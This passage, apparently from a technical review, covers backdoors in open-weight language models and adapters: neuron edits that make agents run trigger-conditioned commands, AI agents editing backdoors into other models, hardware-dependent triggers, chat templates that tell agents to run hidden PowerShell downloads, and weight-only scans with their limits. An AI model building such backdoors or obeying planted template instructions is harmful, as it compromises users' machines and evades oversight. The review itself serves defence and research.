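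The researchers also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token collection. In a single training run, the trigger then worked on 1.4% of prompts. That dose is ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found were enough to make a model write gibberish, so their number does not apply to more complicated behaviour that has to survive later training. But even at 1.4%, an agent that encountered the trigger in 1,000 tasks would run the command about 14 times.

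A scan that examines only what changed after pretraining would miss the backdoors in both experiments, as it would with *Gaperon-8B*. Adapters and fine-tunes made from the poisoned models may still inherit these backdoors.

### Changing fewer than ten neurons

Some scans depend on traces of training. Microsoft's scanner, which tries to recover an unknown trigger, relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave few or no memorised examples to find.

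In 2023 the company Mithril Security used direct editing to make an open model state a particular falsehood, uploaded the result to Hugging Face and showed that its scores on standard tests stayed normal. In November 2026 Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft applied the idea to agents in *Lazare, veni foras*. In each of three open models, they altered fewer than ten neurons (the individual units of an MLP block) that normally have almost no effect on the output. After the edit, those neurons made the model write a chosen command when the trigger appeared. Like the command in Dong and colleagues' experiment, it could fetch and run a larger program, even if it was only a few tokens long.

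The table gives results for two of the models. The trigger was text that appeared while the agent was working, for example in a tool's output.

| Model | Neurons changed | Example sessions used | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | none seen |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | none seen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | none seen |
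| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | none seen |

The Nemotron tests included 2,169 sessions without the trigger, so the backdoor probably activates by mistake in fewer than about 0.14% of such sessions. That makes it much stealthier than the blended adapters of Chen and colleagues, some of which misbehaved on a third of ordinary inputs.

Attack success means something narrower here than in most adapter experiments. Zeng and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and checked whether the model predicted the whole command, which only printed a harmless word. They let triggered models write and act freely only in a supplementary check on Nemotron.

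Another test used a command that would delete a decoy folder, written in the format each agent program expects. On the Qwen model, the attack succeeded 75% and 26% of the time for two programs whose formats were in the fitting data, and 40% of the time for a third whose format was not. An attacker who doesn't know what software the victim uses would be similarly unsure whether the command would work.

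Ordinary tests gave little sign of the backdoors. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks and two edited versions each completed 37, but with one attempt per task, that gap could easily be chance. On two sets of competition math problems, the edited versions' single-attempt scores were within about four points of the original's.

### Finding the edited neurons

These edits leave visible traces, although theorists have proved that some backdoors can be undetectable. Zeng and colleagues built a scan that looks for unusual neurons in the model's last MLP block, using only the weights and no clean original for comparison. In a test on 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints, it flagged 32 of the edited ones (91.4% recall) and 3 of the clean ones (a 9.7% false positive rate).

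With only 31 clean files, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The reported recall is probably too high. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models, and the researchers split the files at random, so most test files were closely related to files used to build the scan. The test shows that the scan can recognise more examples of a known attack, and Zeng and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of edit.

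They also asked two AI agents to inspect each checkpoint separately, with up to two hours per file. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of 114 edited checkpoints and only 1 of 103 clean ones, but it reached no decision on the other 102 clean files. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean files and flagged 2, but it also labeled 47 of the edited checkpoints clean. A hub could not use Astra to approve uploads, because Astra never cleared a file, and Opus 5.5 would have approved about two in five of the backdoored files.

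A defender who has the declared base model has a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the checkpoint with that base model, because fine-tuning changes many weights, whereas their edit makes large changes to a few. An attacker might try to hide the edit by fine-tuning the model afterwards, but this could also damage the backdoor.

### AI agents that make the edit

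An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, came up with the original idea behind Zeng and colleagues' attack in February 2026. By November, agents could carry out a whole attack. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 put backdoors in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The agents edited the weights without any training and designed the triggers, which were changes to the image too faint for a person to notice.

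Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content. When the trigger was added to images they would otherwise have flagged, the edited models rated 93% to 100% of those images safe. The models' scores on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points. The smallest edit changed 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights, or 0.0003%. Completed runs on these models took 1 to 2.5 hours and cost $9.80 to $29.12. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six attempts.

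On two models that read text in images, the agents' backdoors produced the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. The lowest figure came from scanned receipts, where the attack succeeded on 100% of the squarer images but 55% of those two to three times as tall as they were wide. When the attack failed on a receipt, the model still gave a corrupted answer instead of the right one.

Text-only models are also vulnerable. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit backdoors into other language models. They report a mean attack success of 99.2% at an average cost of $1.74 per run, with general ability staying within 1.7 points of the original models. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines a stricter version of the task, in which the editing model receives the weights and a description of the desired backdoor but no examples, and cannot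 run the target model until it has finished the edit.

A scan that extracts memorised poison will find none in a model that never trained on any. A scan for the broad changes typical of fine-tuning may also miss an edit confined to a few thousand weights. Scanning only one likely location can miss some edits too, because their location varies. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, the edits were in the final layer in 17 of 18 runs, which suits a scan like that of Zeng and colleagues. But on one of the image-screening models, both of Dabholkar and colleagues' agents concentrated on the first layers of the language model, and on another, one agent edited the part that processes images.

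Dabholkar and colleagues tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, as a defence. One backdoor kept working perfectly at both 8 and 4 bits. In another model, 4-bit storage removed the backdoor and left ordinary ratings almost unchanged, but 8-bit storage made the model's output unusable. Several other edited models also broke when quantized, while the unedited versions kept working, so an unexpected failure after quantization may be a reason to inspect a checkpoint.

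An auditing agent with access only to the weights did better, flagging all seven backdoored models from the completed runs and no clean ones. Seven is a small sample, though, and a method that catches only two-thirds of such backdoors would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Zeng and colleagues' much larger test, in which both agents missed many edited files, is a better guide to what such an audit can do. Neither study's attackers were trying to hide their changes from a weight scan, and an attacker who did try would probably be harder to catch.

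### Vendor demonstrations and hardware triggers

In October 2026 the security company Pillar Security announced BadEngram, a demonstration of a backdoor in open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The Datatech Times article *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is based on the company's announcement, so it is not an independent test.

*Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by the security company CertiK, shows that the same model file can trigger a backdoor on one machine but not on another. The researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a modified Qwen model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 processor. The weight files had identical hashes, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

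The difference arose because the Mac rounded certain extremely small numbers to zero, while the A100 kept them. CertiK trained the model so that this discrepancy changed its decision. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the same method could make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

In June, the academic paper *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) had reached a similar result with a backdoor that needs no trigger in the input. The backdoor activates when the model runs on a chosen platform, and it can make the model write code with exploitable flaws. The tests used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on NVIDIA graphics processors, Google's AI chips, and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. A tester on a different platform could try any number of prompts without seeing the target behaviour.

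A behavioural audit therefore applies only to the hardware and software it was run on. It may no longer apply if the model is later compressed or compiled, because both can change the model's arithmetic. Checking the file's hash does not help when the model moves to another machine, because the file stays the same. A weight-only scan would read the same numbers on every machine, but it would have to recognise a pattern that is harmless on one machine and harmful on another.

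## What has been found on public model hubs, and what metadata can show

Researchers planted the backdoors described so far in order to study them. Investigators have also documented several cases of criminals publishing harmful model files on public hubs. In those cases the harm came from malicious code or altered settings, and nobody has shown that the weights themselves contained a backdoor.

### The Malspark scan

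As part of a security project called Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. By the next day, Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a file several times.

All five repositories held models in GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights, settings and chat template in a single file and is popular for running models on personal computers. Düzgün's tool reads the templates and looks for stray data in the files, without running any model. In this scan it read 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

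Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, came from an account called Mir2k. Each file had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, where the software that runs GGUF models never reads. In one file the trojan was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. The chat template instructed the model to start every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. Loading the model did no harm, but pasting that line into a command window would unpack and start the trojan, which could then steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

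The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Only the timdedid models have a trigger. Mir2k's instruction applied to every answer, so anyone who tried the finished version would have seen the strange command immediately. Even the timdedid trigger was crude by laboratory standards, because many ordinary questions contain "What is".

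Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious. This rate covers only hidden data and altered templates that the tool could recognise. The tool does not examine what the weights do, so the rate does not estimate how many models have learned backdoors. The tool can also rebuild a suspicious file without the malicious parts, but it copies the weights unchanged, so any learned backdoor would remain.

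### How an altered chat template works

Nine months earlier, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) had shown in experiments how well this kind of attack works. A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers separating the user's words, the model's words and the operator's instructions. The chat template assembles this text before every answer. It can contain conditions, which ordinary templates use, for example, to list the tools an agent may call.

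If C is the original template, m is the conversation and p is a hidden instruction, the altered template C′ works as follows:

- if the user's latest message contains the trigger, C′(m) = p followed by C(m)
- otherwise, C′(m) = C(m)

The second line makes the attack hard to find by testing, because without the trigger the model receives exactly the same text from the altered template as from the original. The added code was fewer than ten lines long, and templates can run to hundreds of lines.

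Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy barely changed when they used the altered template without the trigger, or the trigger with the original template. In another experiment, the phrase "include references if relevant" made the models add a link the attacker had chosen. The average success rate was 90% for a visible link and 81% for one hidden in a comment.

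Agents were vulnerable too. One altered model used a web browser to shop in a mock store. In all four trials that reached the checkout page, it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout. On AgentDojo, a standard security test for agents, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time with two models and 19% with a third. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%.

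These success rates are comparable to those of many learned backdoors, and the attacker only has to edit some text. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. Their screenshot of one, a modified Phi-4, shows a completed security scan with no warnings. They told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about the problem, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the criminals' November files while they were online.

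Still, an altered template is much easier to find than a learned backdoor, because it is readable text and there is usually an original to compare it with. Fogel and colleagues published a check that extracts the template from a downloaded file and lists every difference from the original publisher's version. But many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, and the check would flag all of these changes. A scanner could instead look for the attack's typical structure, where code adds a new system instruction if it finds a certain phrase, but an attacker could disguise that code.

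People could also check templates by reading them, which nobody could do with weights. By Fogel and colleagues' count, the GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. A small team could review that many, and would then only have to read new ones.

### The search for a learned backdoor published with malicious intent

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously uploading a learned backdoor to a model hub. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026, including a report by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. Matsuoka classes these as ordinary malicious code. Dong and colleagues' earlier search of vulnerability reports also found no backdoored adapters.

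Some published accounts give a different impression because they use "backdoor" loosely. The Next Web (2026) describes models that security companies found in 2024 as containing "hidden backdoors", but JFrog's example was code that gave an outsider control of the computer when the file loaded. The article also reports that Protect AI found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models, out of more than four million examined. Those totals count issues in files, most of which may be harmless, and do not measure what the models learned.

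AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that the risk of a model with a hidden trigger "has already happened in the wild", citing PoisonGPT, a model Mithril Security edited in 2023. However, Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT as a demonstration rather than an attack, and the model's false output did not depend on a secret trigger.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that learned backdoors are rare on hubs. The large scans described here looked for code and altered templates, so they would have missed any learned backdoor. Victims might not notice one either. For example, if a backdoored security filter lets an attack through, its owner has little reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake.

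There are better reasons to expect few learned backdoors on public hubs. Malware that runs when a file loads can steal passwords within seconds, whereas a learned backdoor is useless until someone deploys the model, the trigger appears in its input and other software acts on the output. A criminal who wants a trigger can also get one by editing a template instead of the model's weights. But cost is becoming less of an obstacle, because AI agents can now edit a backdoor into the weights for a few dollars.

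### What the hubs' scanners look for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub's antivirus scan covers every file and runs each time someone changes a repository. Cisco announced that it would supply this service with an updated version of ClamAV, an antivirus program. However, in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German article about the Malspark findings, KIberblick interprets the hub's documentation as limiting the scan to files under 2 gigabytes. The name of one of Mir2k's models gave its size as 9 billion parameters, which would exceed that limit even at 2 bits per weight.

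The hub also shows results from its own pickle scanner and from the scanners of two outside companies, all of which look for harmful code. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner looks for code inside model files and analyses whether it is malicious. Hugging Face describes Protect AI's scanner as catching exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes the same observation about safetensors and hub scanners, and also argues that no scanner could recognise a learned backdoor before its trigger appears. That claim is too strong, since Zeng and colleagues' weight-only scan caught most of their edited checkpoints. Hubs could add similar scans, which would have the same limitations.

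Existing scanners also miss some malicious code. In 2025 ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. Their pickle files were broken in a way the hub's scanner could not handle, but the malicious part still worked. heise online's *Hugging Face* adds that ClamAV and Protect AI found no problem with the file either, and that it looked like a proof of concept rather than a real attack. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that the hub marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked.

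ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a more recent case. On 24 November, JFrog found an account, operated by an AI agent, that had published a password stealer disguised as a fine-tuned Llama model. Five hours later, the account uploaded another model, which contained no weights, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories that day.

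A warning does not always lead to removal. The LoRA repository that Ali reported in May 2026 was already marked unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

### The metadata that comes with an adapter

Before downloading an adapter, a user sees the scan results alongside several other pieces of information, most of which the publisher supplies. The table shows how far a user can verify each one.

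| Item | Who supplies it | Can a user check it? | What it reveals about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Publisher | Not from the file; the user has to confirm who owns the account | Nothing |
| Model card (the description) | Publisher | Partly, by testing its claims | What the adapter is supposed to do |
| Licence | Publisher | Only against the licence of the base model | Nothing |
| Stated base model | Publisher's training software, but the publisher can edit it | Partly; the matrix sizes have to fit | Nothing directly, but a comparison needs it |
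| Rank and target modules (the matrices it changes) | Publisher's training software, but the publisher can edit them | Yes, from the names and sizes of the matrices | Almost nothing |
| Reported scores | Publisher | Yes, by repeating the test | Performance on ordinary inputs |
| Download count | Hub | No | Nothing |
| Scan badge | Hub and its partners | Yes, by running similar scanners | Nothing about learned behaviour |

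A well-known model's name in a repository title proves very little because, as KIberblick points out, anyone can put it there. Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after models that were expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B", apparently so that people searching for those models would find them.

Download counts can mislead in the same way. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 was among the hub's top trending models when HiddenLayer found it. According to The Hacker News (2026), it had received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and the attackers may have inflated both numbers. Even a genuine download count would not show that the repository was safe.

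The stated base model matters more, because a user needs it to run the adapter and a defender needs it for comparison. The sizes of the adapter's matrices show whether it fits that model, but every fine-tuned copy of the model has matrices of the same sizes, so the publisher could have trained the adapter on an altered copy without the sizes revealing it. The loading software also fetches whatever model the configuration file names, so a harmless adapter could bring in a backdoored base model. Users can avoid this by getting the base model from its original publisher and checking its hash.

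A configuration file can cause code to run and can change how a model behaves. In the password-stealer case, the configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who allowed the repository's code to run would start the malware before the software read any weights. An adapter's configuration also contains α, the constant that scales its update. With the rank unchanged, doubling α doubles the update and may change the model's behaviour considerably without changing the weights file, so a user who verifies an adapter should check both files.

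An adapter's rank and target modules are easy to verify, but a backdoor can work at many ranks and in common combinations of matrices. This metadata mainly helps defenders choose which clean adapters to compare with when calibrating a scan.

Repeating a test can expose a publisher who invented the scores. But the publisher of a backdoored adapter may not need to lie about its scores, as Lelle's two filters showed.

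### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

The simplest established way to check where a file came from is to compare hashes. A function such as SHA-256 computes a 64-digit hexadecimal number from a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. If a downloaded file's hash matches the published one, the file is identical to the one the published hash was computed from. The published hash must come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash listed beside it.

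A digital signature links the hash to its publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record describes how the publisher made the file, including the base model, the training data and the software. An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into a finished product, such as its models, adapters, datasets and code libraries.

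None of this shows that the publisher was honest. Someone who trains a backdoored adapter can publish its correct hash, sign it and name the right base model, leaving out only the poisoned examples. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file does not establish that the file is safe. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, describe backdoored models as nearly undetectable through bills of materials. An honest publisher may also unknowingly sign a backdoored model if an attacker planted documents in the training text.

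Records would be more informative if an outsider could repeat the training from the listed data and get the same weights. But small differences in hardware and software usually prevent an exact match, and few publishers release all of their data.

Use of these methods is also inconsistent. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, finds that few people use Hugging Face's model signing and that there is no standard way to verify models across platforms. According to Fogel and colleagues, GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of who has handled them. The people who convert models to this format are often volunteers unconnected to the original publisher, so even a signed original would not protect most users of the converted file.

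These records are still very useful because they prevent substitution. An organisation can store the hash of a file it has checked and refuse any other version until someone has checked that too. Mir2k uploaded its models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then added the malicious instruction on 26 November. A team that had pinned its copy to the first version would not have received the instruction, but it would still have had the trojan at the end of the file.

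Signatures would also help if someone broke into the hub itself. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Matsuoka reports that investigators found no altered models, datasets or packages among those the hub had distributed. Users had to trust that finding, but they could have checked the files themselves if publishers had signed them with keys kept outside the hub.

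Records also make it possible to find and remove copies of a file. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories from the Malspark scan. That day KIberblick found that one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the model without downloading it, because its SHA-256 hash matched the one Düzgün had published. A company can search its own computers for the same hash to find copies, even renamed ones.

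Hash matching finds only exact copies. Compressing a model or merging an adapter into it changes the file's hash, and an attacker can change the hash by altering one byte. For merged and converted models, a bill of materials is more useful. If a company has merged an adapter into six products and recorded each merge, it can find all six as soon as someone reports the adapter.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, lists signing and provenance checks among the measures for preventing attacks, and revocation and notifying users among those for recovery. Scanners belong to a separate group, for detection. A hash or signature cannot reveal a backdoor, and a recall can begin only after someone has discovered it.

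## Scans that read only an adapter's weights

A weight-only scan looks for evidence of a learned backdoor in an adapter's weights, without running the adapter. It would suit a hub well because it doesn't require guessing the trigger, and some versions take less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. Several teams have reported perfect or nearly perfect detection, mostly on adapters they made themselves.

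The scans summarise an adapter's weights, or train a classifier on them, and compare the result with adapters whose history the researchers know.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

An adapter's update to one matrix, BA, works like a set of separate channels. Each channel responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output, and its singular value sets its strength. Ordinary training might use many channels at similar strengths. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is a much simpler rule, so most of its effect might go through a single strong channel.

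Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a scan on this idea. If the singular values of an update are σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ, from largest to smallest, and S is their sum, the scan computes:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the overall size of the update
- the concentration, σ₁/S, which is the strongest channel's share of the total
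- the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ with pᵢ = σᵢ/S, which is high when the channels have similar strengths and low when one dominates
- the kurtosis of the entries of BA, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

The table compares two invented updates with four channels each.

| Statistic | Singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 1 | 8 |
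| Frobenius norm | 2 | 8.09 |
| Concentration | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 0.71 |

In the right-hand column, S is 10, so the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.71. Doubling all four singular values would double the largest value and the norm but leave the concentration and entropy unchanged. This invariance to scale is useful because the size of an update also depends on ordinary training choices such as the learning rate.

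The table omits kurtosis because singular values do not determine it. A 4 by 4 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values 1, 1, 1, 1. So does a matrix whose 16 entries are all 0.5 or −0.5 in a suitable pattern, although its entries are much more even in magnitude.

The scan computes these five statistics for each of the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention block, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

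Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the scan on three small base models. For each one, they trained 400 clean adapters on eight public datasets covering tasks such as following instructions, solving maths problems and writing code. They also trained 100 backdoored adapters, half with the rare token "cf" as the trigger and half with the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up between 1% and 5% of the training data for the backdoored adapters. The researchers trained the logistic regression on these 500 adapters, then tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters it had not seen. It classified all 100 correctly for each base model.

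No single statistic did as well. The table shows the AUC of each one on the 500 training adapters, averaged over the four matrices. The researchers reversed the direction of a statistic where necessary, so no value can fall below 0.5.

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
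| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The two measures of size are the weakest statistics on every base model, and the best statistic differs between models. A high value of the same statistic can also suggest a backdoor on one model and a clean adapter on another. The researchers therefore fitted a separate logistic regression for each model.

In some adapters, the strongest channel revealed part of the target behaviour, which was to print "HACKED". For one Llama matrix, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by how strongly this channel pushed the model towards each token. They recorded the rank of a form of "HACK" if one was in the top 20, and 21 otherwise. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 with 1% poison, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%. An analyst could therefore guess the attacker's output from a heavily poisoned adapter,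 but usually not from one with 1% poison.

### How far the perfect score reaches

Every adapter in the main test changed only the attention matrices of layer 21, whereas most real adapters change many layers. Fitting both the task and the backdoor into four small updates may make the backdoor easier to spot than in an ordinary adapter, where it can be spread across layers.

The choice of layer also favoured the scan. The researchers first scored several layers from 0 to 1, using a combined measure of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate, and then standardised on layer 21. That layer scored 0.79 and layer 27 scored 0.74, but layer 3 scored only 0.27 and layer 9 only 0.07. The maker of a real adapter decides which layers it changes, and may well choose ones where the signal is weak.

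The test adapters also closely resembled the ones used to fit the logistic regression. The backdoored ones had the same two triggers, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The test shows that the scan detects new examples of two known attacks, but not whether it would detect a backdoor with a different trigger or wrongly flag a clean adapter for an unusual task.

A more basic gap is that a scan that reads only the attention matrices (query, key, value and output) cannot detect a backdoor in the MLP matrices. The LoRATK attack described earlier can add an MLP-only backdoor to an adapter that changes only attention matrices, and the scan would give the backdoored adapter the same score as the clean original. Extending the scan to the MLP matrices would close this gap, but the extended scan would need new tests.

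### A classifier that reads whole matrices

Sun and colleagues built PEFTGuard, a detector that gives a neural network the adapter's whole update instead of a short list of statistics. The network learns which patterns matter. To train and test the detector, they made PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. It covers seven language models, five kinds of adapter and several types of trigger, including rare words, fixed sentences, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. It deliberately includes some adapters whose backdoors work only part of the time.

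PEFTGuard first multiplies B and A, so that adapters of every rank give matrices of the same size. For Llama 2 7B, it stacks the updates to the query and value matrices in all 32 layers into a block of 64 matrices, each 4096 by 4096, for a total of more than a billion numbers. A convolutional layer, a component common in image recognition, shrinks the block, and a small network then labels the adapter clean or backdoored. In one test, replacing the convolutional layer with simple averaging cut accuracy from 98% to 50%, which suggests that the useful patterns are too fine to survive averaging.

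Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on about 80% of the adapters for each task and tested it on the rest. Across 11 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was between 98.3% and 100%. Separate classifiers for the other base models did about equally well.

They also compared it with four older detectors, which all run the model or read its internal states. The sentiment test used RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, and the instruction-following test used Llama 2 7B.

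| Detector | Accuracy, sentiment | Accuracy, instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 50% | Not applicable |
| AttenTD | 50% | Not applicable |
| PICCOLO | 76% | Not applicable |
| MNTD | 88% | 51% |
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 100% |

Some of the older methods were at a disadvantage. T-Miner was designed for an older type of network, and AttenTD looks for single-word triggers, but the sentiment test used a whole sentence as its trigger. PEFTGuard, by contrast, was trained on adapters with the same attack as the test adapters. The comparison shows that labelled examples of the right attack help, but a defender may not have them.

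### When the attack or the adapter is unfamiliar

PEFTGuard's accuracy on attacks that were absent from its training data is a better guide to how it would do in real use. Sun and colleagues trained it on adapters that sort news articles, using one type of trigger at a time, and tested it on all four types. The table shows its accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
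|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Rare word | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sentence structure | 61.3% | 56.7% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Biblical style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

Accuracy was poor in eleven of the twelve tests on an unfamiliar trigger. The scores were still somewhat informative, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.97 in those eleven. For example, a classifier trained on fixed sentences had an AUC of 0.97 on biblical style but an accuracy of only 64%. It ranked the adapters well, but its threshold was in the wrong place, and a defender without examples of the new attack would not know where to move it.

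Training on three types of trigger at once helped considerably. Accuracy on the fourth type was between 90% and 95% when PEFTGuard also used a training method meant to bring out what the attacks have in common and averaged the weights of three classifiers. This is its most informative result for anyone who has to screen strangers' uploads. It is probably still optimistic, because the fourth attack used the same base model, news task and target answer as the other three.

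A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters had an accuracy of at least 96% at eight other ranks, from 8 to 2048. It also worked on three variants of LoRA. On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, accuracy fell to 50% and the AUC was 0. An AUC of 0 means that every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one, so the classifier separated the two groups perfectly but in reverse. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on AdaLoRA adapters instead, its accuracy was 100%.

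If a new base model's matrices have different dimensions, the defender has to train a new classifier on clean and backdoored adapters for that model. In one test, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy and 200 for 100%. A hub could produce that many for its most popular base models, but probably not for every model that someone has adapted.

### One number for a whole adapter

Lelle looked for a simpler test, a single statistic that anyone could compute in under a second. The adapters for the prompt-injection filter change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in total. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries, to make matrices of different sizes comparable. The statistic is the standard deviation of those 196 values. It is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others.

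On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this norm spread perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones (AUC 1.000). The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 and the backdoored ones between 1.062 and 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴. The separation is very unlikely to be chance, even though Lelle chose the statistic from 19 candidates using the same adapters. The threshold is much less certain because Lelle set it at the highest of the four clean scores, and by symmetry a fifth clean adapter would have a one in five chance of exceeding it.

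Lelle also measured three adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few to produce a working backdoor on this model. They scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the threshold, and the last score was higher than the average for adapters with 15 or 20 poisoned examples. So the norm spread does not seem to measure how well a backdoor works. It may rise when an adapter has to fit training examples that contradict the rest. Flagging a failed attack does a defender no harm, but a clean adapter trained on data with ordinary labelling errors might score high for the same reason.

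Lelle's results conflict with the idea behind the 20-number scan. Among the 19 candidates, measures of how much one channel dominates had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, and Lelle concluded that the backdoor makes updates larger across many matrices rather than concentrating in a few channels. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the average entropy of the MLP updates had an AUC of 0.917, with lower entropy in the backdoored adapters. Differences between the backdoors could explain much of the disagreement. Lelle's only flipped a label and could spread over 196 matrices, while the one in the 20-number study linked a trigger to a fixed word and was limited to four matrices. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

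### Other ranks and other base models

Lelle then trained three clean and three backdoored adapters at each of two other ranks. The norm spread separated the groups perfectly at both ranks, but the scores shifted so much that the old threshold no longer worked. The scores below are again in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Adapters above the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
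| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | None |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | All 30 backdoored, no clean |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | All 3 backdoored, all 3 clean |

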